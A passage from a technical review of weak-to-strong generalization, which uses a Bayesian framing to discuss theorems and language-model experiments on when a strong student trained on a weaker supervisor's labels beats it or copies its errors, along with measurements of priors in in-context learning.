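The student in the Gaussian example could represent its supervisor and still beat it. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that this can happen even when the student fits every weak label perfectly. Their strong model has far more features than there are labels. A few "favoured" features vary much more than the others, and the true answer depends on one of them. The weak model has a subset of the same features, so the strong model can reproduce any rule the weak model learns. The weak model's favoured features stand out less from the rest.

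The weak model trains on n correct labels and does barely better than guessing. It then labels a larger set of questions for the student. Among the weight vectors that fit these labels exactly, the student picks the one with the smallest norm. This rule, minimum-norm interpolation, gives the posterior mean for a student that puts the same Gaussian prior on every weight and assumes no noise, although the student treats yes/no labels as ordinary numbers. A favoured feature needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so the prior makes rules based on favoured features more probable.

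Earlier, a student that assumed no errors had to reject the true concept at the first wrong label. This student can keep the true feature and fit the wrong labels through tiny adjustments to thousands of other features. On a new question, these adjustments largely cancel out, which is why statisticians call the effect benign overfitting. If R is the ratio of the true signal in the student's score to everything else in it, its accuracy is

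1/2 + arctan(R) / π

This gives 53% at R = 0.1, 75% at R = 1 and 97% at R = 10. With enough weak labels, R grows without limit as the problem gets larger.

The numbers of features and labels grow as powers of n. One choice that meets the theorem's conditions gives the strong model n² features, of which n^0.3 are favoured. Both models then fail when they train on n correct labels, but the strong model approaches perfect accuracy when it trains on between n^1.4 and n^1.6 weak labels. For n = 100, there would be 10,000 features, about 4 of them favoured, and roughly 630 to 1,600 weak labels. However, the theorem describes only the limit of large n, and the transition from failure to success is gradual at realistic sizes.

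The student can therefore beat the supervisor even if its prior does not rule out imitation. The Gaussian prior has a positive density at the imitator's weights, but those weights rely mostly on features that the prior disfavours. Wu and Sahai still expect imitation once the labels far outnumber the features, which in this example means well over n² labels. They expect it sooner if the student somewhat favours the direction of the supervisor's errors, which in the Gaussian example would correspond to raising the second weight's variance above 0.01.

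All these students apply a linear rule to fixed features. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a student that learns its own features. It is a small image-recognition network with one layer of trainable filters. Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it guesses on inputs that contain only hard ones. It usually labels inputs with both correctly, and the student can learn the hard signals from those inputs. The proof therefore requires inputs with both signals to be much more common than inputs with only hard ones.

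With relatively little data, the student fits all the weak labels, and whether this does harm depends on exactly how much data it has. With more data, it can reach almost zero error on new inputs while its predictions still differ from many of the weak labels. In simulations, Oh and colleagues found that continuing to train the student until it fit those labels too brought its error back close to the supervisor's. The student learns frequent, strong signals first, but this is only loosely comparable to a prior, because the proof follows the steps of gradient descent rather than a distribution over concepts.

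### How large the gain can be

Random-feature networks make it possible to calculate the best result. These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training changes only the output weights. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a supervisor that has unlimited correct data, so it errs only because it has too few neurons. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the supervisor's answers by gradient descent, starting from zero. Squared error is scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

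On this scale, the student's error cannot fall below the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.2, the student's is at least 0.04. Medvedev and colleagues proved this limit for the random networks themselves in 2025, according to Oliveira and Paquette, who add a corresponding limit for formulas that approximate the networks' errors. They also show that the student can reach the limit, up to a constant factor.

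The weights from the Gaussian example explain the square. In the simplest case, a supervisor with error 0.2 captures 80% of the true signal and adds stray components, as when its weights are (0.8, 0.4) and the true weights are (1, 0). The missing signal contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to its error, and the stray part contributes 0.4² = 0.16. A student can at best remove all of the stray part, which leaves an error of 0.04, the square of the supervisor's error. It cannot raise 0.8 to 1, because gradient descent from zero moves each weight towards the supervisor's value and never past it.

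If the student's output weights have a standard Gaussian prior, the prior variance of each component of the answer equals the speed at which gradient descent learns that component. But stopping early only resembles Bayesian updating. In the original example, with variances of 1 and 0.01, stopping at time 10 gives an error of 0.006, compared with 0.014 for the posterior mean after ten labels. By time 1,000 the network has copied its supervisor almost completely and its error is 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the posterior mean after 1,000 labels.

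The proof that the limit is reachable applies to targets of a single level of complexity and to supervisors wide enough to learn them. It also assumes that the approximate formulas describe real random-feature networks accurately, which simulations support. With a more complex target, there may be no single stopping time that suits every part. In one case the supervisor's error is about d^-3, where d is the number of inputs, and the best student reaches about d^-5, short of the limit of d^-6, the square of the supervisor's error. If the supervisor cannot learn part of the target at all, the gain can shrink to a constant factor, because the student has no labels from which to learn that part.

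### Pretraining as a starting point

The models above assume the student already has useful features. Yao and colleagues use a single artificial neuron to model how pretraining might supply them. A concept is a direction in d-dimensional space, and the neuron applies a fixed function to the input's component along that direction. Pretraining uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the inputs vary most, and the student starts from that direction.

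When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a random start is almost at right angles to the truth, with a typical correlation of about 0.01 at d = 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for targets without a linear or quadratic trend, gradient descent from such a start makes essentially no progress if the number of labels is only proportional to d, even when the labels are correct.

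Pretraining helps if it places the student close enough to the truth. If the student's correlation with the truth is at least some threshold τ, training on weak labels moves it closer on average, apart from a limited bias. To reach τ, the direction found in pretraining must be relevant enough to the task and stand out clearly in the pretraining data. If τ is 0.7, that direction's correlation with the truth must be about 0.71 when it stands out strongly in the data, but 0.90 when it stands out weakly. For three common types of curve, the proof guarantees improvement only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, while simulations suggest that this range can extend to about 50 degrees.

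From inside this region, the limit on the student's expected squared distance from the truth falls towards

step-size term + 2 × (φ/μ)²

where φ measures how far the supervisor's errors distort the direction of training and μ how strongly training pulls towards the truth. Smaller steps reduce the first term. The second is set by the supervisor's bias, so more labels don't remove it. If φ is a tenth of μ, it is 0.02.

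This guarantee does not always show that the student beats its supervisor. The supervisor's direction fits the weak labels perfectly, so training does not move a student that is already there. If that direction lies inside the safe region, the theorem's inequality implies that its squared distance from the truth is at most (φ/μ)², half the limit guaranteed for the student. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only over supervisors outside the region. With τ = 0.7, such a supervisor has a squared distance above 0.6, and the student's limit is below 0.6.

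In simulations, well-placed students quickly beat their supervisor, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards its error, showing the same late imitation as in the Gaussian example.

Treating the student's starting point as a prior is again an analogy. If every direction in 1,000 dimensions were equally probable, the region within 50 degrees of the true direction would have a prior mass of about 2^-390, and pretraining moves the student into that region before it receives any weak labels. But the proof that a student fails from a random start applies to gradient descent, which responds only to the slope at its current position. It does not apply to an exact Bayesian student, which would weigh all directions at once.

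## Experiments that train strong language models on weak labels

The theorems reach different conclusions about whether a student trained directly on weak labels can beat its supervisor, because their assumptions about the student's prior and the supervisor's errors differ. In experiments with language models, the student has sometimes beaten its supervisor and sometimes not. The researchers did not measure any priors in bits, so their results can test the direction of the Bayesian predictions but not the size.

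### The original results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had learned only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. One of the three kinds of task they tried was reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

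| Task | Weak labels | Passes over the labels | Share of the performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as checking answers to science questions | The supervisor's probability of "yes" | 2 | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The supervisor's choice of first move | 5 | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
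| Comparing chatbot answers | The supervisor's probability that one answer is better | 1 | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. The Bayesian account predicts this if more pretraining makes the true concept more probable relative to the imitator.

In chess, by contrast, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap with a given supervisor, because their ceiling kept rising while their accuracy after training on weak labels levelled off. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Such a student can still beat its supervisor, and so count as a success by the usual measure, even though training on the weak labels made it less accurate. The pretraining data may be one reason. It contained games by players rated 1800 or higher, who did not always play the best move, so "what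 a decent player would do here" may have had a higher prior than "the best move".

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. In all three kinds of task, the rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of yes/no questions. A student that makes no errors agrees with it on exactly those 80%. If the student agrees on 88%, both must be wrong on at least 8% of questions, so the student has copied at least two fifths of the supervisor's errors. The students therefore ended up between the true concept and the imitator, as we would expect from the calculation with partial imitators.

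### Changing what the student knows beforehand

Reward modelling gave the worst results, and Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. They improved the results by adding a step before the weak training, in which they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, with no information about which answers people preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training.

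Adding this text comes close to manipulating the prior directly. The text did not identify the better answers, but it could have made the difference between good and bad answers more prominent to the student. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may still have leaked some information about quality.

The language tasks have a similar problem, because pretraining may have covered them. Burns and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the students were DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each student's fixed features, using 40,000 of AlexNet's labels. The smaller student reached 60.7% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct labels, while the larger reached 64.2% and 74.9%. A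 useful prior can therefore come from unlabelled data alone. The result is equally consistent with the theorems about errors the student cannot represent, because a linear classifier on fixed features can express only some of AlexNet's mistakes.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. On seven language tasks, this worked poorly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels. Five yes/no labels contain at most five bits, so the largest models must have nearly identified the right concept without them. The prompts also described the task in words, for example by asking whether an answer to a science question was correct, and this description may have helped more than the labels.

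### Students from different stages of pretraining

Yao and colleagues varied the prior most systematically. They took 154 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a smaller model such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. One task was to compare chatbot answers for helpfulness, and the other was to compare them for harmlessness. They trained each checkpoint for one pass over 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons and repeated every run with five random seeds.

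On the helpfulness comparisons, roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Accuracy rose over later checkpoints, then fluctuated around a plateau. OLMo and the harmlessness comparisons showed the same overall pattern.

The early failures support the Bayesian account only weakly. An early checkpoint has less knowledge and poorer features as well as a less favourable prior. The supervisor stayed the same throughout, so at the earliest checkpoints the student may have been the weaker of the two models, and almost any theory would predict failure in that case. The Bayesian account more specifically predicts that two checkpoints that do equally well when trained on correct labels should perform differently when trained on weak labels if one learns the supervisor's errors more easily. The study did not test this.

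Yao and colleagues also examined what predicts the student's accuracy after weak training. For each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activations. They compared the probe's accuracy with the student's using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. They did the same with the checkpoint's loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. They plotted the probe results for the first 50 checkpoints.

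| Student and task | R² with probe accuracy | R² with loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

They conclude that the probe predicts substantially better. That holds in three of the four cases, but for OLMo on helpfulness the two predictors are equally good. The Bayesian account predicts the correlation if concepts that a linear probe can read also have a high prior.

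The close relation between the student and the probe could also have a less interesting explanation. According to the main text, the students' pretrained layers were frozen, but according to the appendix, the students were fine-tuned. If the layers were frozen, the student was a linear classifier on nearly the same features as the probe. The study would then have compared two versions of one classifier, trained on correct labels and on weak ones, so a close relation would be expected.

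The plateau is ambiguous too. Yao and colleagues attribute it to errors in the weak labels. The Bayesian calculation gives a similar reason, since making an already probable truth more probable adds few bits and does not lower the imitator's prior. But the probes' accuracy also levelled off, even though they were trained on correct labels, so the plateau may only reflect the limit of what these models can learn about the comparisons.

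Yao and colleagues' simulations avoid some of these confounds because the students differ only in their starting point. A concept here is a direction in 200-dimensional space, as in their theorem about pretraining as a warm start. The supervisor's direction has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, which is a distance of 1. A student that started with a correlation of 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 ended closer to the truth than the supervisor, but those correlations correspond to distances of 0.77 and 0.45, so they were ahead before they received any labels. In a more informative run, a student started further from the truth than its supervisor and still ended up closer, as long as the training steps were neither too small nor too large.

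### Letting the student keep its own answers

If the student's prior is better than the supervisor's labels, training could give the student's own answers more weight. Burns and colleagues did this with an "auxiliary confidence loss", which replaces the weak label on each example with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's answer + α × student's current answer

The student's answer is first rounded to yes or no, with a cutoff that makes half of each batch "yes". Over the first fifth of training, α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others, and then stays constant.

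Suppose the supervisor is certain of "no" and a large student leans towards "yes". Once α has reached 0.75, the target is 75% "yes", so this example no longer pushes the student to change its answer. As shown earlier, giving every label a constant lower weight λ only postpones imitation, because the errors still add up. Under the confidence loss, however, a disagreement can persist through any number of labels, unless labels on similar questions shift the student's answer. The schedule for α also resembles the proposal to count early labels more than later ones, since the supervisor's share of the target falls from 100% to 25%.

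On the language tasks, the method raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few of the most successful cases, they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor, so they had come closer to the true concept than to one that imitates the supervisor.

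The confidence loss also preserves the student's own mistakes, which may be why it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also depends on the student not having already adopted the supervisor's answers. When Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, the confidence loss recovered only 4.6% of the gap on average, which was more than ordinary training recovered there but far less than the confidence loss recovered on the original tasks. The researchers also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held back the largest model and about half the language tasks until the end, which makes it less likely that the gains come from tuning.

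Burns and colleagues tried simpler ways to hold the student near its starting point: stronger penalties on large weights, dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training), and LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of changes. None gave a significant improvement. If the prior matters as much as the Bayesian account implies, we might have expected at least one of these methods to help.

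The failures are only limited evidence against the account, because general-purpose penalties may treat the truth and the errors alike. The example with a Gaussian prior showed that a penalty helps much less when it does this. Burns and colleagues suggest another reason for the failures: their students were already poor at imitating the supervisor, so there was less imitation to prevent. They describe these experiments as preliminary and did not tune the methods fully.

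They also rewarded students for answering a question and its paraphrase the same way, and saw no improvement on the tasks they tried. This would make sense if the supervisors' errors were mostly factual, because the consistency that Lang and colleagues study does little against such errors.

### Selecting the labels

The Bayesian account predicts that fewer labels can be better if they are more accurate. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this by keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when they were about 70% to 80% accurate.

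The information content of the labels gives a similar threshold. With random flips, a 60%-accurate label contains at most 0.029 bits and an 80%-accurate one 0.278, as calculated earlier, so keeping the best tenth of a 60%-accurate set would lose almost no information if the kept labels were 80% accurate. A label from a 75%-accurate set contains 0.19 bits, so keeping a tenth of that set would lose information even if every kept label were correct. The match may be a coincidence, because real supervisors don't err at random and thousands of labels should have given an ideal student more information than it needed.

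Another experiment used only correct labels but restricted them to easy questions. Chess puzzles suit this because the website that supplied them rates their difficulty. Burns and colleagues trained students on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or above. The students did about as well on these hard puzzles as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. But they improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more.

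This fits the calculation for error-free labels. Concepts that differ only on hard puzzles fit the easy ones equally well, so the student's answers to hard puzzles depend on its prior. On language tasks, large students trained only on easy questions often did well on the full range, which suggests a more favourable prior. But students generally did better when their training included harder questions, so reliable labels on easy questions do not fully replace labels on harder ones.

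### Learning a persona without learning the mistakes

Yes/no labels mix the concept a supervisor is teaching with the supervisor's errors. In their 2024 experiments, Somerstep and colleagues separated the two by having small models teach larger ones a pirate persona. The supervisors were four small chat models, including Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, and the student in the main comparison was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The student had no instruction to adopt a persona, so it had to learn this from the examples. GPT-4o then scored the student's answers to two sets of 100 questions from 1 to 10, separately for content and style, and the researchers averaged ten scores for each.

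Training directly on the weak answers taught GPT-3.5-Turbo the persona but substantially lowered its content score, and the drop was larger when the weak answers were worse. With label refinement, content scores were close to or above the original model's. An experiment in which small models taught larger ones to explain science through analogies gave a similar result.

In one example, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5-Turbo listed "conduct", "construct" and others. After training on Falcon-7B's answers, it replied in a pirate's voice that it would be "instructin'" the user to find rhymes, and gave none. The student seems to have become something like the careless pirate described earlier, a partial imitator that takes few bits to describe. A fixed list of Falcon's factual mistakes would not explain this failure.

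The success of refinement supports the prediction that a student choosing among its own concepts can adopt the persona without copying the errors. It does not test whether the imitator has zero prior probability, as the guarantee requires. Testing this would require increasingly long prompts to see whether the student eventually starts copying errors.

Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two methods from Burns and colleagues, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the student. One was bootstrapping, in which a small model trains a medium one and the medium one trains the largest. Bootstrapping reduced the drop in accuracy, but the student still learned the supervisor's faults. The other was the confidence loss. Because they could not change OpenAI's training procedure, they approximated this loss by giving every training question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from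 the student. The student stayed more accurate but picked up less of the persona.

The Bayesian account predicts this last result, but yes/no tasks had provided no clear test of it. Giving the labels less weight protects the student from their errors but limits, to a similar degree, how much it learns of what they are meant to teach. Refinement struck a better balance between protection and learning.

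Bootstrapping also gave mixed results in the original experiments by Burns and colleagues. It helped on chess, especially for the largest students, but made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Each step in the chess experiment used 50,000 new puzzles, so the full chain used more puzzles than the single-step baseline.

### Why weak training fails on mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test because the supervisor makes errors in the same ability that the trainers want. Somerstep and colleagues first trained three small models on correct solutions to word problems. These models then wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini learned from those solutions. GPT-4o checked whether both the reasoning and the final answer matched the answer key.

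Weak training never improved GPT-3.5-Turbo on either dataset, whichever small model had written the solutions, and often made it substantially worse. Refinement improved GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o-mini also did better with refinement than with weak training, but gained little over its original performance.

Somerstep and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K in their 2025 follow-up. GPT-3.5-Turbo again learned no mathematical reasoning from training on weak labels, and refinement again did worse than training on high-quality solutions from a capable language model. These results match their theorem that neither weak training nor refinement converges on the desired behaviour, though a finite experiment cannot show that the gap would remain with unlimited data.

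Burns and colleagues reported that training on weak labels usually succeeds, while Somerstep and colleagues found that it fails. The findings differ partly because Somerstep and colleagues also require the student to beat its own earlier performance.

The Bayesian account suggests two further reasons. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were already chat models that tried to solve problems correctly when asked, so the true concept already had a high prior probability. The student could learn little more from weak solutions about what the trainers wanted, but it could still learn the supervisor's errors. The students in the original experiments had only learned to predict text, so they could learn what the task was even from weak labels.

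Worked solutions also contain far more evidence than yes/no labels. In the running example, a wrong label shifts the odds by 2 bits towards the imitator. To use an invented figure, if each word of a 100-word solution were on average half a bit more probable under "write as this small model writes" than under the student's own style, the whole solution would shift the odds by 50 bits, and two solutions would cancel the 100-bit prior advantage. Copying a style of reasoning is not the same as copying errors, but a small model's method and its mistakes are hard to separate in mathematics, which would help explain why a student learns both.

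### Longer training and more labels

The most distinctive Bayesian prediction is that, as a student sees more weak labels, it should first become more accurate as the labels single out the true concept, and then less accurate as the supervisor's errors add up.

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during training. When the two were closer in size, accuracy usually rose throughout. Larger students' accuracy could fall further because it had first risen further above the supervisor's.

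The researchers measured how much the decline hurt performance by finding the best point to stop training, using correct labels that real trainers would not have. Stopping at that point recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end on the language tasks, and about 5 points more on the chatbot comparisons. These gains may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value. Stopping at the best point helped less with the confidence loss, as one would expect if that method reduces imitation.

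Trainers without correct labels can stop training when the student best predicts the supervisor's answers to questions it has not trained on. On the language tasks, this method gained about 5 of the 15 points. If the late decline came only from learning the supervisor's rule better, agreement on new questions would have kept rising, and the method would never have stopped training early and would have gained nothing. Some of the decline was therefore probably ordinary overfitting, in which the student memorises particular labels on its second pass through them. An exact Bayesian student would not overfit in this way.

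The chatbot comparisons are cleaner evidence because those students saw each label only once, so longer training also meant more labels. Their accuracy often began to fall well before they had seen all the labels. Of the experiments discussed here, this comes closest to showing that additional weak labels lead a student that outperforms its supervisor to imitate it instead. But the students still generally ended up more accurate than their supervisors, so they did not fully imitate them, and Burns and colleagues did not test whether they would with more labels.

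The number of training steps also grew with the number of labels. A network trained by gradient descent might learn the broad pattern first and the supervisor's errors later simply because the errors take more steps to learn. Yao and colleagues' design cannot separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more steps either, because every student made one pass through the same 4,000 labels, a limit they chose to reduce overfitting.

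At the running example's rate of 0.4 bits per label, those 4,000 labels provide 1,600 bits of evidence for the full imitator, yet students from later checkpoints still beat their supervisors. If these students updated like the Bayesian student, the prior advantage over the full imitator must have exceeded 1,600 bits. An advantage that large is plausible for a supervisor with a billion parameters, and it would mean that the early decline Burns and colleagues saw came from partial imitators.

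A student that has begun to copy its supervisor may still represent the true concept. On a group of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the pretrained model with correct labels, and the probes averaged 72% accuracy. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probes, accuracy rose to 78%, noticeably higher than that of the fine-tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Weak labels had thus made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Trainers with some reliable labels could use them to recover the true concept.

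A direct test of the Bayesian prediction would vary the number of distinct weak labels while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Researchers could train three students on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels, repeating the smaller sets as needed. They would then count how many of the supervisor's errors each student copies on new questions, where memorised labels don't help. If evidence accumulates as the Bayesian calculation predicts, the student with the most labels should copy the most errors. If only the length of training matters, all three should copy about the same number.

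## Measurements of priors and updating in language models

Experiments with weak labels measure how accurate a student becomes, but not what prior it started with. Researchers have estimated priors in other ways, mostly by adding examples to a model's prompt and recording how its answers change. Few of these experiments involve a weak supervisor, but they test whether language models have anything like a prior and a Bayesian update, and some quantify both.

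### Reading a prior from a learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, worked out how quickly an ideal Bayesian learner would pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If there are two candidate tasks, n examples of one of them multiply the odds in its favour by

(P⁺ / P⁻)^(K × n)

Here P⁺ is the probability of a typical example under the right task, and P⁻ is its probability under the other task. K measures how much of each example's evidence the model uses, so it has the same role as the exponent λ in the earlier proposals for giving labels less weight. If P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.2 and K is 0.5, each example adds one bit of evidence for the right task. If that task starts 10 bits behind, the two tasks are equally probable after ten examples.

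Arora and colleagues find the prior and the other values by fitting the resulting curve to a real model's answers. As a check, they trained small models on artificial text from five equally common sources. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, consistent with the sources. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with a typical error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the best of three formulas that contain no prior.

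The Bayesian formula had no such advantage on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, where all four formulas had average errors of 16% to 17%. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that Bayesian updating is compatible with how these models behave. A good fit is not evidence that a model has a prior if a formula without one fits just as well.

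An intervention gives stronger evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* combines examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its answers towards some concept. The proposed log odds of that concept are

b + γ × N^(1 − α) + a × m

where b is the prior log odds, N the number of examples and m the strength of the steering. The constants γ and a convert examples and steering into evidence. If α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before.

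The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes/no answers in a persona it would normally avoid, such as a psychopath's. Steering shifted the whole learning curve earlier or later, as a change in the prior should. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, and 0.97 with the number of examples at which the model switched to the persona. The switch was abrupt, like the one from the true concept to the imitator in the running example.

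However, the researchers inferred b from the curve, and their estimate depends heavily on α. Suppose a persona takes over at 64 examples, and each example near that point adds 0.25 bits of evidence. If evidence accumulates evenly, the persona started 16 bits behind. If it grows with the square root of the number of examples (α = 0.5), the persona started 32 bits behind. Checking the model's answers before it has seen any examples may not determine b, because a model can give the persona's answer to a question for other reasons.

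### Putting the prior and the labels in conflict

Flipped-label experiments test the prior more crudely. Researchers reverse the labels of the examples in the prompt, so that a favourable review is labelled negative, and see whether the model reverses its answers too. The test questions keep their correct labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples perfectly scores 0%.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that the ability to follow reversed labels emerges as models get larger. When labels were reversed, the accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning weakened this ability, and training models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored it, even though the training included no reversed labels.

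Later results for small models conflict. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels on 51.6% and 52.6% of questions in two sets of film reviews, about as often as random guessing would. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, so it must be zero when two labels are swapped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found instead that every model it tested could learn flipped tasks, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters.

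A model's score at one prompt length cannot show whether the model has a strong prior or makes weak use of the evidence. Larger models might follow reversed labels because their prior on the reversed rule is higher, or because they update more on each example. Distinguishing these explanations would require the whole learning curve.

Reversal is also an unusual rival to the true concept because "give the opposite answer" takes very few bits to describe and every reversed example contradicts the truth. At 2 bits each, ten reversed examples favour reversal by 20 bits, whereas ten weak labels from the running example favour the imitator by only 4. A small model's errors are much harder to describe than a reversal. These differences may explain why larger models follow reversed labels more readily, while the larger students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues copied fewer of their supervisors'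 errors.

### Whether updates in the prompt are consistent

A Bayesian learner cannot learn about the world from data it generates itself. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60%. If it generates more flips and adds them to its prompt, its prediction will move up or down, but the average prediction over many such continuations should stay at 60%. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

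Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several versions of GPT. Given 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. They also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty shrank as it was given more real flips. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given few flips.

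Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their tests use small artificial datasets, and they expected long model-generated sequences to go wrong even if the model deviated from Bayesian updating only occasionally. But a model that fails these tests has no single prior from which all its predictions follow, so an estimate of Δ could depend on the order of the examples.

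Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests and measure how much the failures worsen prediction by comparing a model's total log loss with that of an exact Bayesian predictor. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction on two-symbol sequences and 0.039 bits on four-symbol ones. For the 14-billion-parameter version, it was 0.011 and 0.022 bits. They mixed 1% uniform guessing into the scored predictions to prevent very large losses. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies observed so far.

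These losses are small, but they reveal little about the imitator. A concept with a prior of 2^-120 or 2^-60 has almost no effect on early predictions. But in the running example, raising the imitator's prior from 2^-120 to 2^-60 would bring it level with the true concept after 100 labels instead of 250. A model can therefore predict almost exactly as a Bayesian would and still give the imitator the wrong weight.

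Consistency also seems to decline in longer interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the correlation between models' changes of belief and those Bayes' rule would produce fell as the interaction went on. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends martingale tests to question answering, where there may be no agreed likelihood to compare against.

A model can also form a sensible belief but fail to use it in its predictions. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, and some of their updates matched the Bayesian posterior, but these gains did not reliably lead to better predictions. Similarly, a student model could infer the concept its trainers intend but not use it to answer.

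Language models follow Bayes' rule much more closely when they reason explicitly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their beliefs as evidence arrived. In one test, the models had to classify invented proteins from measurements, so memorised facts could not help and the researchers could compute the correct posterior. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models computed exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they also had access to code, they could approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

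A student that reasons this well could in principle consider which mistakes its supervisor is likely to make, instead of treating them as independent label flips. But calculating a posterior from a prior stated in the prompt is a different process from fine-tuning, and skill at the calculation does not reveal the prior that fine-tuning acts on.

### A contest between two strategies during training

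Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study changes to a network's weights in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, and their work comes closest to the calculation with the imitator. In one experiment, small networks learn to predict the colours of balls drawn from urns. Each urn in a fixed set has its own mixture of colours, and each training sequence comes from one urn.

One strategy, *memorising*, is to assume that the balls come from one of the urns used in training and infer which one. The other, *generalising*, is to allow for any mixture of colours. Memorising fits the training data better but takes more bits to describe, because the description must include every urn. The imitator likewise fits better but takes more bits to describe.

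For intermediate numbers of urns, the networks first behaved as if they were generalising and later switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues model this as a change in posterior odds. In simplified form, the log odds of memorising after N training steps are

γ × N^(1 − α) × (advantage in fit) − (penalty for extra description length)

They estimated the description lengths by compressing the code and data each strategy requires. They then fitted three constants to the networks' predictions and tested the formula on other training lengths and numbers of urns. Across this task and two others, the calculated probability of memorising correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with how close the networks were to that strategy. The formula also correctly predicted that the switch would come disproportionately later as the number of urns grew.

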